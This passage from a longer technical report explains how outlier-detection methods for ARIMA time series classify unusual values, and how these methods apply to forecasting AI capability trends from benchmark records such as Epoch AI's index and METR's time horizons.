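If 18 of 20 residuals have a spread of 0.5 and the other two are the +5.8 and −5.5 from the example, the ordinary standard deviation is about 1.85, which reduces the additive statistic from 16.0 to 4.3. Omitting one residual lowers the spread only to about 1.35, because the other large residual remains, and the statistic is 5.9. Trimming 5% also removes one residual, so it gives the same result. The median method gives a spread of a little under 0.6 and a statistic of about 14. Since an additive outlier in a random walk always creates two large residuals, the median method is the safest of the three for a short series of this kind.

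In simulations of outlier-free series, the trimmed method produced the highest test statistics, while the other two methods gave similar results to each other. Chen and Liu used the omit-one method to measure detection rates, and it also needs less computing on long series.

### Choosing the critical value

A threshold of 2 is far too low when searching a whole series for outliers, though it would be reasonable for a single test at a date chosen in advance, because the largest of many statistics is often above 2 by chance. Chen and Liu simulated series without outliers from 11 ARIMA models, at lengths of 50, 100, 250 and 1,000, with 500 series for each combination, and recorded the largest statistic of each type in every series. For innovational outliers, the value that only 5% of these series exceeded rose from about 3.4 at length 50 to 4.0 at length 1,000. For level shifts, it ranged from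 2.3 to 3.4, depending on the model and the length.

They recommend a critical value of 3.0 for series of 100 to 200 observations, a higher one for longer series and 2.5 to 2.9 for shorter ones. They also advise trying several values to see whether the conclusions change. The lower values for short series favor finding outliers over avoiding false alarms. In a clean series with 50 independent standard normal residuals, the chance that at least one exceeds the critical value in absolute value is about 17% at 2.9 and 46% at 2.5. The joint regression can remove some of these false alarms, but it uses the same critical value.

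The U.S. Census Bureau uses stricter defaults, which depend on how many observations the program searches. They are 2.99 for 8 observations, 3.16 for 12, 3.42 for 24 and 3.80 for 96. In a series of 12 AI releases, a statistic of 3.0 would count as an outlier under Chen and Liu's guidance but not under the bureau's. If a forecast depends on a statistic between the two thresholds, the analyst should report that they disagree.

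### How often the procedure finds the right outlier

To measure detection, Chen and Liu simulated 500 series for each of several models and outlier sizes. Every series had 100 observations, so the study doesn't show how detection changes with series length. In the single-outlier cases, the outlier came at the 40th observation and was 3, 4 or 5 times the residual spread. A detection counted as correct only if the procedure identified both the outlier's date and its type.

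The table gives the correct detection rates for the ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 0.6 and a critical value of 3.0. This model is the closest to a capability series among those in the published single-outlier results, because its level can change permanently.

| Type | 3 × spread | 4 × spread | 5 × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| Temporary change | 61% | 92% | 99% |
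| Level shift | 66% | 92% | 99% |
| Innovational outlier | 55% | 85% | 96% |

The procedure also flagged an average of 0.2 to 0.4 ordinary observations per series as outliers. Raising the critical value to 3.5 almost eliminated these false alarms, but the procedure then detected only 32% to 47% of the smallest outliers. Lowering it to 2.25 found more of the small additive outliers but produced four or five false alarms per series.

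Too many corrections also make a series look more predictable than it is. In the series with an additive outlier of 5 times the spread, the true spread was 1. The average estimate was 1.30 with no correction, 0.94 with a critical value of 3.0 and 0.70 with a critical value of 2.25. Prediction intervals based on the 0.70 estimate would be about 30% too narrow.

These results are favourable partly because the simulations used normally distributed shocks and the analyst knew the form of the ARIMA model. Chen and Liu also tried other distributions, such as the exponential, in which large values are expected. The procedure found the extreme values but could not distinguish outliers from ordinary results of that distribution. If AI progress usually consists of many small gains and a few large ones, the procedure would flag the large gains even though they are part of the usual pattern.

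### Level shifts that look temporary

Detection was much worse for level shifts in series that tend to return to a fixed average. When each deviation from the average was 0.6 times the previous one plus a new shock, Chen and Liu's procedure correctly identified 22% of level shifts that were 3 times the residual spread, 62% at 4 times and 89% at 5 times.

*Detecting Level Shifts in Time Series* (Balke, 1991) explains why a level shift can be misclassified as an innovational outlier. When a series has a lasting jump, most scores before it are below the overall average and most scores after it are above. High scores therefore tend to follow high ones and low scores low ones, so an ordinary fit overestimates persistence. For example, if a long series of unrelated values with a variance of 1 has a level shift of 5 halfway through, the estimated persistence coefficient is about 0.86, although the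 true one is zero. In a model with such strong persistence, the effect of any large shock fades slowly, so the shift can be fitted as an innovational outlier.

Balke tested Tsay's procedure on simulated series with this problem. In one setting, the true persistence coefficient was 0.8 and the level shift was more than eight times the residual spread. The procedure correctly identified the shift in 6% of the series and misclassified it as an innovational outlier in the other 94%. Chen and Liu's first stage is essentially Tsay's procedure, so it starts from the same distorted fit. Their later stages may correct some of these errors, but we can't tell how many by comparing the two studies, because they used different degrees of persistence.

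For example, the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Britain fell sharply in early 1983, when a seat-belt law took effect. Tsay's procedure classified the fall as an innovational outlier, a drop of about 25% in February whose effect would gradually fade. Balke's modified procedure found a permanent fall of about 18% from January. It adds a second search that starts by assuming no persistence, then combines the outliers from both searches and drops those that aren't significant. The second search has the opposite weakness to the first, because it finds too many level shifts when the persistence is real.

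*The Identification of Multiple Outliers in ARIMA Models* (Sánchez and Peña, 1997) lists confusion between level shifts and innovational outliers first among the main problems with existing procedures. Sánchez and Peña recommend not comparing the test statistics for the two types directly, because their critical values can be quite different when there are no outliers. Chen and Liu's simulations support this, since chance alone produced larger statistics for innovational outliers than for level shifts, particularly in models without differencing (modelling changes instead of levels). Choosing the larger statistic therefore favours the innovational outlier.

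In AI forecasting, confusing an innovational outlier with a level shift is harmless if the forecaster uses a random walk with drift, but not if the model treats scores as deviations from a fixed trend line. Such a model predicts that scores will return to the line after an innovational outlier but stay above it after a level shift.

Leaving an outlier type out of the search can also split one event into several outliers. Chen and Liu analysed monthly sales of American variety stores from 1967 to 1979, which dropped in 1976. When the procedure searched only for additive and innovational outliers, it found six, including three innovational ones in consecutive months from April 1976. When it searched for all four types, it found only three, including a single level shift of about −16% in April, and the residual spread fell by about 10%. Burman and Otto attribute the level shift to a real event,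 the closure of the W. T. Grant chain.

### Slope changes

The four types do not include a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of growth. In a random walk with drift, an increase of *c* in the drift adds *c* to every later residual. In the search, each of these additions is indistinguishable from a separate level shift of size *c*.

Suppose growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year, as in Epoch AI's two frontier series. With quarterly scores, *c* is 2 points. If the residual spread is 0.5, new residuals average 4 times the spread, and the procedure tends to report a new level shift every quarter while the fitted drift stays near its old value. A forecaster who accepts these shifts as separate events keeps the old drift and predicts a return to 6 points a year. If the spread is 1.0, new residuals average only twice the spread and most fall below the critical value, so the procedure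 reports few outliers or none. The estimated drift then becomes an average of the old and new rates.

Several level shifts in the same direction are therefore a reason to test for a slope change directly. One way is to analyze the changes between releases instead of the scores, because a slope change in the scores is a level shift in their changes. Balke did this with American hourly compensation and found that quarterly growth rose by about 0.7 percentage points in 1968 and 0.5 in 1972, then fell by 1.2 in 1982, when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down. Tsay's procedure missed all three changes on the same growth rates and detected only an additive outlier in 1960.

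The analyst can also add a ramp, an effect that grows steadily from a chosen date. The Census Bureau's program accepts ramps with specified start and end dates but doesn't search for them. If the date is known in advance, the method in McLeod and Vingilis (2005), *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, gives the probability of detecting a ramp of a given size, which can show whether a short series has a realistic chance of revealing one. When level shifts reflect a change in the process behind the data, SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* suggests the more drastic option of fitting separate models to different parts of the series, as Epoch AI did.

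### Deleting, replacing and modelling a point

Once the procedure identifies an outlier, the analyst can delete the score, replace it with an estimate, or keep it and model its effect. In the quarterly example with scores of 160.0, 169.3 and 167.3, the middle score is an additive outlier.

Deleting the outlier works only if the analyst leaves a gap in its place. The change from 160.0 to 167.3 then covers two quarters, and 7.3 points is close to the expected 7.0. If the analyst closes the gap, the software treats the 7.3 points as one quarter's change. This creates a new outlier with a residual of 3.8, or 7.6 times the spread.

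Subtracting the estimated effect of 5.65 points from the score gives a replacement of 163.65, exactly halfway between the neighbouring scores. In general, Chen and Liu replace an additive outlier by interpolating between earlier and later scores, without using the faulty one. They replace an innovational outlier with the model's prediction from earlier scores alone.

A replacement is only an estimate. An example in the documentation for IMSL's *ts_outlier_identification*, which implements Chen and Liu's procedure, changes one value in the Canadian lynx data from 2.557 to 3.557 to imitate a measurement error. The software correctly finds an additive outlier but replaces it with 2.740, which removes 82% of the error. Treating replacements as real observations in later fits also leads to underestimating the residual spread, because interpolated values fit the model too well. In a random walk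 of 13 scores, replacing one score in the middle lowers the estimated spread by about 4% on average.

To model the effect, the analyst keeps 169.3 in the data and adds a variable that equals 1 for that release and 0 for all others. The regression estimates an error of 5.65 points with a standard error of 0.35, so the analyst can report both the correction and its uncertainty. Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard explain in *Detecting shocks* that giving an observation its own parameter in an ordinary regression is equivalent to deleting it. The same holds for an additive outlier in an ARIMA model if the deleted value leaves a gap in the series.

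The choice matters more for a level shift. Suppose the scores are 160.0, 169.3 and 172.9. Deleting 169.3 does not remove the jump, because 172.9 is still 5.9 points above the old path. Replacing 169.3 with the predicted 163.5 moves the jump to the next release. To correct the series, the analyst must subtract the shift from every score from 169.3 onward and then add it back to the forecasts, since future models should keep the gain.

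A level-shift variable avoids this. The Census Bureau's program sets the variable to −1 before the shift and 0 afterwards, so forecasts continue from the latest level. Modelling the shift also keeps it out of the estimated drift. In a series with 20 quarterly changes, an unmodelled jump of 5.8 points would raise the estimated drift by 0.29 points a quarter, or nearly 1.2 points a year, as if a similar jump happened every 20 quarters on average.

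Burman and Otto are wary of adding a variable for every detected outlier, because the number of variables depends on an arbitrary threshold and an outlier near that threshold may disappear when new data arrive. In their study of 60 Census Bureau series, they added variables only for outliers that had an identifiable outside cause or that the search kept finding as the series grew. They also applied partial corrections to values with statistics between 2.5 and 3.0, so that a small change in a statistic could not switch the whole correction on or off. In the construction series, they linked 37 of the 44 consistently detected outliers to extreme weather.

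## Whether correction improves forecasts, and why the newest point is the hardest case

Correcting an old outlier usually changes an ARIMA forecast very little, though it can make the prediction interval much narrower. When the outlier is the newest score, correcting it can change the forecast by the full size of the jump, and the series contains no evidence about which correction is right.

### Parameter bias and carry-over

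An outlier can bias the estimated parameters, such as the drift. It can also carry over, meaning that the forecast starts from the faulty score and inherits its error even if the parameters are accurate. A regression line has only the first problem, because its forecast depends on the scores only through the fitted level and slope. An ARIMA model can have both problems.

Suppose a random walk with drift is fitted to 21 quarterly scores and the last one is 6 points too high. The carry-over from that score raises the forecast by 6 points at every horizon. The error also raises the estimated drift by 6/20 = 0.3 points a quarter, which adds another 1.2 points over a year, for a total of 7.2. If the same error affects the tenth score instead, the point forecast doesn't change, because the error alters neither the starting value nor the estimated drift. But the prediction interval becomes too wide.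 If the ordinary spread is 0.5, the two large residuals around the faulty score raise the estimated spread to about 2.0, which makes the interval about four times as wide as it should be.

Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found the same pattern more generally. Ledolter derived how much ignoring an additive outlier increases the mean squared forecast error, and split the increase into a carry-over effect and bias in the parameter estimates. In the special cases examined, the increase was small unless the outlier was close to the forecast origin. Prediction intervals were much more sensitive, because an outlier inflates the estimated variance of the shocks.

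How recent an outlier must be to affect the forecast much depends on the model. In the ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 0.6 and no drift, the forecast is a weighted average of past scores. The newest score has a weight of 0.4, and each earlier score has 0.6 times the weight of the one after it. A 6-point error therefore adds 2.4 points to the forecast if it is in the newest score, 0.9 if in the third newest and 0.3 if in the fifth. In a series of thirteen frontier releases, the newest five are more than a third of the data.

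Correcting outliers reduces parameter bias fairly well, even when the outliers are near the end of a series. In one of Chen and Liu's simulations, the true persistence coefficient was 0.6 and the last two of 100 observations were outliers. The average estimate was 0.44 without correction and 0.55 with correction at a critical value of 3.0, close to the 0.57 they obtained by giving the model the dates and types of the outliers.

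Carry-over is harder to remove. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a series in which each value is π times the previous one plus a shock, so the forecast *h* steps ahead is πʰ times the last value. Leaving an outlier out of the estimation of π keeps it from distorting the estimate, but if the outlier is the last value, the forecast still starts from it. The forecaster also has to change the starting value, which means deciding how much of the unusual score will last.

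### Why the last observation cannot reveal the type

The proof uses the earlier formula for the size of an outlier, in which *x* is the residual pattern of each type:

ω̂ = Σ*e*ₜ*x*ₜ / Σ*x*ₜ².

Both sums run from the date of the suspect release to the end of the series. If the suspect release is the last one, at date *n*, each sum has a single term.

The value of *x* at that date is 1 for every type. The model predicts release *n* from earlier scores, which the outlier has not affected, so the whole initial effect ω goes into the residual, whether that effect will later vanish, fade or last. The types differ only in what they do to the residuals after date *n*, and there are none yet. For an additive outlier, a temporary change, a level shift and an innovational outlier alike,

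ω̂ = *e*ₙ and τ = *e*ₙ/σ̂.

Chen and Liu conclude that it is "impossible to empirically distinguish the type" of an outlier at the very end of a series. Whichever of the four types the analyst chooses, subtracting *e*ₙ reduces the last release's residual to zero and leaves every earlier residual unchanged. All four types therefore fit the data equally well, so no criterion based on fit can choose between them. The same is true of a slope change that begins with the newest release, because so far it also affects only that release's residual.

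The four types nevertheless lead to different forecasts. IMSL's *TS_OUTLIER_FORECAST*, which accompanies the detection software, forecasts the series without outliers and then adds back each outlier's remaining effect. For an outlier at the forecast origin, it adds nothing if the outlier is additive and the whole jump if it is a level shift. The routine also has a fifth category, "Unable to Identify".

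Its prediction limits don't reflect this ambiguity. In the documentation's example, a simulated series of 280 observations has a level shift of 2.5 at observation 150. The software identifies the type correctly but adds only 1.73 to the forecasts. The limits for the first forecast are ±1.97 both with and without the outliers, so they include no uncertainty about the size of the shift. The estimate was 0.77 too low even with 130 later observations, and an outlier at the forecast origin has no later observations.

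### What the wrong type costs

In a companion paper, *Forecasting time series with outliers* (1993), Chen and Liu propose a partial remedy. The analyst estimates the parameters and outlier effects with the usual procedure, then searches again near the forecast origin with a lower critical value, because an outlier missed there can carry over into the forecast. A lower critical value is easier to justify near the origin than across the whole series, because at any single date an ordinary shock exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in either direction only about 1.2% of the time.

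A lower threshold helps to detect an outlier but not to classify it. Chen and Liu examined forecasts that assumed the wrong type of outlier and found that statistical procedures may be unable to determine the type near the end of a series. They recommend strategies for limiting the effect on forecasts and suggest that their findings may justify combining statistical forecasts with judgement.

To see how much the type can matter, suppose capability has been rising by 14 points a year and the newest release is 6 points above the trend. The table shows the forecast gain over the next year, measured from the old trend's value on the release date.

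| Explanation of the jump | Excess over the old trend after a year | One-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 0 | 14.0 |
| Temporary change, multiplied by 0.7 each month | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| Innovational outlier, ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = 0.6 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| Level shift | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Level shift, and the pace rises to 20 points a year | 12.0 | 26.0 |

Treating a level shift as an additive outlier makes the forecast 6 points too low at every future date, and the opposite mistake makes it 6 points too high. At 14 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress, so the predicted date for AI reaching some threshold would be about five months too late or too early.

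A temporary change is a sensible compromise one month ahead, when 4.2 of the 6 points remain, but a year ahead it gives almost the same forecast as an additive outlier. The result also depends on the unit of time, because Chen and Liu's factor of 0.7 applies to each observation. The gain would be 14.5 with seven releases a year and 15.4 with quarterly data.

The slope-change row is only an illustration, because one release can't show how much the pace has changed. If the previous release came a quarter earlier and faster growth since then explains the whole jump, the new pace is 38 points a year and the one-year gain is 44. Few forecasters would believe that, but it fits the series as well as the other explanations do.

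### Robust smoothing in simulations and sales data

Comparisons of corrected and uncorrected forecasts mostly come from outside AI. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, tested a method that limits the effect of each unusual value as it arrives. Ordinary Holt–Winters smoothing keeps running estimates of the level and trend. It moves the level part of the way towards each new observation, updates the trend from the change in level, and forecasts by extending the trend. The robust version treats any observation more than two standard deviations from its prediction as if it were exactly two away. It also uses measures that large errors can't dominate to estimate that standard deviation and to choose how quickly the level and trend respond.

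Gelper and colleagues simulated 1,000 series for each setting. Each series had a slowly changing level and trend, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both methods used 100 observations to forecast the next one. In two settings, outliers replaced about 5% of the noise values.

| Simulated data | Mean squared error, ordinary | Mean squared error, robust |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.76 | 1.86 |
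| Outliers in both directions, standard deviation 20 | 7.00 | 2.10 |
| Upward outliers of about 20 | 32.26 | 2.21 |

The robust method's squared error is about 6% higher than the ordinary method's on clean data, but on contaminated data it avoids most of the error that outliers add. Parameter bias explains part of the difference. Upward outliers reduced the average weight the ordinary method gave each new observation from 0.36 to 0.14, so it responded slowly to genuine changes. The robust method's weight fell only from 0.39 to 0.37.

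A cruder correction fitted a straight line to a moving window of the data and replaced any value more than two standard deviations from the line with the fitted value. On clean data from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, it raised the squared error from 1.58 to 4.25, compared with 1.67 for the robust method. The ARIMA series wandered away from straight lines, so the rule kept replacing good observations. A forecaster who cleans AI scores by comparing them with a straight trend also risks replacing good observations.

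Gelper and colleagues also used monthly sales of telephone extensions in part of Canada. A price promotion produced two extreme values in the last two months before the forecast. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for the ordinary method, 174 for the crude correction and 37 for the robust method. The robust method did well because the promotion's effect was temporary. If sales had stayed at the new level, its forecast would have missed.

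The simulations also could not measure the cost of discounting a real jump, because every outlier in them was an error with no effect on later values. Only about one series in twenty had an outlier in the final observation. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses accuracy after a level shift, because it treats the first few observations at the new level as outliers.

A simplified calculation gives some idea of the delay. Suppose the level shifts by 6 points, the standard deviation is 1.2 (about the scatter around Epoch AI's line), the trend stays fixed and both methods give each new observation a weight of 0.39. After three releases, the ordinary method's estimate has moved 4.6 of the 6 points. The robust method's estimate has moved only 2.8, because it can move by at most 0.39 × 2.4 = 0.94 points per release.

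### Dropping the extreme months of the pandemic

In April 2020, American unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Economists had to decide quickly how to handle such values. Most of the discussion concerned vector autoregressions, which are related to ARIMA models and predict each of several series from the recent values of all of them.

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, estimated a model of eleven economic series using only data up to January 2020. They published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Each forecast still started from the latest figures, so the pandemic data could not bias the model's parameters but could still carry over into the forecasts.

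The carry-over was severe at first. In May 2020, once the April figures were in, the model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. Instead, GDP recovered to its earlier level and unemployment fell below 6%. Including the extreme months in the estimation made the forecast even worse, because the model then predicted that GDP would be down by more than 40% at the end of 2020, rather than about 20%.

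The median response in a survey of professional forecasters was much more accurate than the model's forecasts in those first months. Schorfheide and Song presume that the respondents used other data and judgement about how unusual the recession was. From July onwards, the model's forecasts were about as good as the survey's. This supports Chen and Liu's case for judgement, because the forecasters outperformed the model mainly when the extreme values were new.

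Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the extreme months but allowed their shocks to be larger than usual. They estimated that the standard deviation of the shocks was about 17 times normal in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. An observation's weight in the estimation falls with the square of this factor, so April counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. This is almost the same as dropping April, and they agree that dropping the extreme months is acceptable for estimating parameters.

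They disagree about prediction intervals. Lenza and Primiceri warned that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty" because it ignores the chance that large shocks will continue. In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they softened this to "may underestimate". Their own wider intervals depended on the assumption that the extra volatility would fade by about 20% a month, which they could not yet check because their data ended in May 2020. If shocks started at 20 times their normal size, that rate would leave them at six times normal in November.

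Schorfheide and Song compared the approaches in 2021 and found that they gave mostly similar central forecasts and differed mainly in their intervals. They judged Lenza and Primiceri's interval for GDP unreasonably wide and recommended dropping March to June 2020. But their own results partly support the warning, because after July 2020 unemployment fell so fast that it fell outside the 90% interval of the model that excluded the pandemic data. With only seventeen forecast dates, all from one episode, Schorfheide and Song compared plots instead of calculating accuracy statistics, so the evidence doesn't settle how wide the intervals should have been.

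Carriero and colleagues provide a more formal comparison, using 16 monthly series. One of their models estimates the probability that each month is an outlier, with shocks 2 to 20 times their usual size. Another is set in advance to treat values more than five interquartile ranges from the median as missing, which removes their carry-over as well as their effect on the parameters. This second model usually gave narrower intervals, but from March 2020 to February 2021 it fitted the data far worse than a model with no special treatment of outliers. Its predictive likelihood, which measures how much probability the forecasts gave to what then happened, was about 950 log points lower. The model that estimated outlier probabilities fitted best.

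Adding outlier terms to a model mattered less in ordinary times. For 1975 to 2017, Carriero and colleagues found that it made very little difference to point forecasts, though it sometimes made a larger difference to the accuracy of the whole predicted distribution. This agrees with Ledolter's result that outliers mainly affect forecast intervals, unless they occur close to the forecast origin.

The pandemic was in one respect an easier problem than an unusual AI release, because economists knew when the disruption began and what had caused it. They still disagreed about how long its effects would last.

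### Weighting the forecasts by outlier type

Instead of choosing one type, a forecaster can make a forecast for each and weight it by the probability that its explanation is correct. If explanation *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, forecast *m*ᵢ and forecast variance *s*ᵢ², the combined forecast and its variance are

*m* = Σ*p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ and *V* = Σ*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ² + Σ*p*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *m*)².

The last sum is the uncertainty about the type, which a forecast based on a single correction leaves out.

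For the 6-point jump, suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 35% to an additive outlier, 15% to a temporary change, 40% to a level shift and 10% to a level shift with a faster pace. The weighted average of the four forecasts is a one-year gain of 17.6 points. If each separate forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and most of its variance comes from not knowing which explanation is right. None of the four explanations implies a gain of 17.6 points, so it is better to report the separate forecasts and their weights alongside the average.

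The weights can't come from the newest score alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each type of jump after seeing the score is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how likely the score was under that type. The size of the jump therefore changes the probabilities only if the forecaster expects different sizes from different types, for instance if scoring errors rarely exceed 2 points but real advances sometimes reach 6. Otherwise the forecaster needs outside evidence, such as a retest or results on other benchmarks.

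The frequency of past outliers could help too, but the AI record is short. Carriero and colleagues used more than 60 years of monthly data to estimate outlier probabilities, which ranged from about 0.3% a month for housing starts to 3.2% for real income. Epoch's series of reasoning models has only thirteen observations, so any estimate of how often its jumps turn out to be errors would be mostly guesswork.

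The next score is much more informative. Suppose the series records the best new model each quarter, ordinary shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the next score is 1 point below what a level shift predicts. That result is about 18 times as likely after a level shift as after an additive outlier, allowing for uncertainty in the size of the original jump. The probability of a level shift rises from 40% to about 81%, and the probability of an additive outlier falls from 35% to 4%. The combined one-year gain, measured from the same starting point, rises from 17.6 to 19.6.

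Different starting weights would change these figures but probably not the direction. A sceptic who began with 80% on an additive outlier, 10% on a level shift and 5% on each of the other two would now give the level shift about 58% and the additive outlier 25%.

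## Why AI release data strain the procedure

Chen and Liu tested their outlier procedure on simulated series of 50 or more evenly spaced values, all with the same error variance. Epoch AI's frontier series of reasoning models has thirteen values at irregular dates. Some scores are much more precise than others, and all but the fixed reference scores can change when Epoch updates the index. The series also omits every model that failed to set a record, which removes much of the evidence needed to tell one type of outlier from another.

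### Few releases at uneven intervals

The gaps between records in Epoch AI's series range from 16 to 104 days. An ordinary ARIMA model treats the records as evenly spaced, so it predicts the same gain after a short gap as after a long one.

Uneven gaps between releases can create an outlier. The average step in the series adds 2.2 points, but OpenAI's o1 scored 6.0 points more than o1-mini, the previous record holder. With the median-based estimate of the residual spread, o1's level-shift statistic is 3.3, which exceeds both Chen and Liu's threshold for short series and the Census Bureau's. However, o1 arrived 96 days after o1-mini, and at the average daily rate the record would have risen by 3.9 points in that time. If the expected gain and the variance of the shocks both grow with the length of the gap, o1's statistic falls to 0.8. The most unusual record is then o3, which scored 2.4 points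 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days later and has a statistic of 1.6.

The time-horizon series is also missing some models. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because METR can't test every model and gives priority to those whose results will inform risk assessments. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Any of these could have set a record, so a jump on the chart may span a release that METR didn't measure.

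### Unequal errors

The procedure divides every residual by a single estimate of the spread. In Epoch's series, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. If the errors are roughly normal, a deviation of 3 points is 3.5 standard errors for o1 but only 1.5 for Claude Fable 5, so no single threshold suits both. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150, so any error in its benchmark results shifts the other models' scores relative to it.

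On METR's chart, the newest models tend to be the hardest to measure. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on modelling choices, using about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Reasonable alternatives to its S-curve changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, by a factor of about 1.5, and generally had less effect on other models. One check replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fitted without those failures dropped more steeply.

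Noise in task lengths probably also inflates the best models' horizons. Tasks with overestimated lengths are overrepresented among those listed as longest, and only the best models have horizons in that range. METR's rough correction lowered frontier horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. The newest point on the chart is therefore the least certain and the most likely to be too high.

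### Past scores that change

Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change an old model's score. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now includes seven more benchmarks.

The effect can be large enough to create or remove an outlier. In 2025, Ho and colleagues published capability estimates on a different scale, which can be converted to ECI points by matching the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. After conversion, o1-mini scored 138.3 and o1 scored 141.2, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 6.0 points in the September 2026 data. The jump that looked like a level shift when counted in steps would have looked ordinary a year earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini was also just ahead of o1 in the 2025 estimates, which would have made it a record, but it is now 1.2 points behind. Some of these changes may have arisen because people tested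 the models at different settings.

Ho and colleagues also refitted their scale 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), close to the 0.55 in the main analysis.

Joining two versions of a measure is even riskier. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had scored on both its original and its current task set. A gap of one doubling on the old version matched about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If a forecaster used old scores for early models and new scores for later ones, the trend could appear to speed up at the join. Costa calculates that a sample of seven models can reliably detect only a stretch of at least about 25%, so the true figure is uncertain. It is safer to keep a dated copy of each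 version and run the whole outlier search within one version.

### What happens when only records count

Suppose a forecaster tracks the best score so far each month. The score follows a random walk with a drift of 1.2 points and a residual spread of 0.5, and it now stands at 160.0. The forecaster predicts 161.2 for the next month, but a faulty test gives a new model 167.0, which is 5.8 points too high.

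A month later the best new model scores 162.4, exactly on the old path. This is below the record, so the series stays at 167.0. The change is zero and the residual is −1.2, the lowest possible value because a record can't fall. An additive outlier of this size should produce a residual of −5.8. The series stays flat for four months and rises in the fifth, when the old path passes the false record.

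| Test statistic | After one flat month | After four flat months |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Temporary change | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Level shift | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The additive outlier is the correct type, but it never has the largest statistic. With this drift, it could have the largest after one month only if the error were smaller than about 2 points. The statistics for a temporary change and a level shift are almost equal after one month, but their forecasts for a year later are 177.5 and 181.4, compared with 176.8 on the old path. As the flat months accumulate, the temporary change's statistic becomes clearly larger than the level shift's, and its forecast is close to correct even though it is the wrong type.

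The error also hides real progress. If scores rise 14 points a year, as in Epoch's reasoning series, a false record that is 5.8 points too high keeps accurate scores off the frontier for about five months. In a list that shows only the records, those months appear only as a longer gap before the next entry.

A model that really was five months ahead of its time would produce the same sequence. GPT-4 is a possible example. It scored 3.2 points above the fitted line for non-reasoning models in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, while Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The long lead looks real, but GPT-4's 90% interval is more than 9 points wide, and the June 2023 version scored 4.3 points lower. The sequence of records can't show how much of the lead was measurement error.

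If a test underrates a model that should have set a record, the model usually drops out of the series. Scores that are too high stay in, so the frontier tends to be too high. For two equally capable models whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher score is on average 0.85 points above the truth. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it. However, that difference determines whether a records-only fit includes the model.

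A trend line fitted only to record-setting models is slow to show a slowdown, because it excludes new models that fall short of the record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, scored about 2.1 points below Epoch AI's trend line. They also scored below Claude Fable 5, so neither is included in the fit. Adding them would lower the slope from 14.2 to 13.5 points a year and the forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1.1 points.

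### Changing the data or the model

The simplest remedy is to fit all main releases, whether or not they set a record. In the monthly example, the score of 162.4 would then enter the series with a residual of −5.8. The statistic would be 16.4 for an additive outlier and 11.6 for a level shift. Ordinary releases vary more than records do, but even if the spread were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the additive statistic would still be larger, at 5.5 compared with 3.9.

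The difficulty is deciding which releases are comparable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came out three weeks after Claude Fable 5 and scored 6.6 points lower. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper, so the drop doesn't mean Claude Fable 5's score was wrong. A forecaster has to compare models of a similar class or allow for the usual gap between classes.

Another option is to convert the scores to a regular grid, such as one value per day, so that standard ARIMA software will accept them. This turns Epoch's thirteen scores into 636 daily values but adds no information. If the software treats those values as independent, the standard error of the slope will be about seven times too small.

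The choice of filling method also affects the outlier search:

- Carrying each record forward gives 623 days with no change and 12 with a jump. The median-based estimate of the spread is then zero, and every record counts as an outlier.
- Drawing a straight line between records spreads o1's 6.0 points over 96 days, at 0.06 points a day, so no single day looks unusual. It also fills in earlier days using a later score, which gives any test of past forecasts information that nobody had at the time.

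A continuous-time state-space model handles irregular dates without inventing data. It separates the true capability level μ from the measured score *y*:

μᵢ = μᵢ₋₁ + δΔᵢ + ηᵢ,

*y*ᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is the time since the previous release and δ is the drift per unit of time. The shock η has a variance proportional to Δᵢ, and the measurement error ε has its own variance *r*ᵢ for each score. When a score arrives, the model moves its estimate of the level by a fraction *P*/(*P* + *r*ᵢ) of the difference between the score and the prediction, where *P* is the variance of the prediction.

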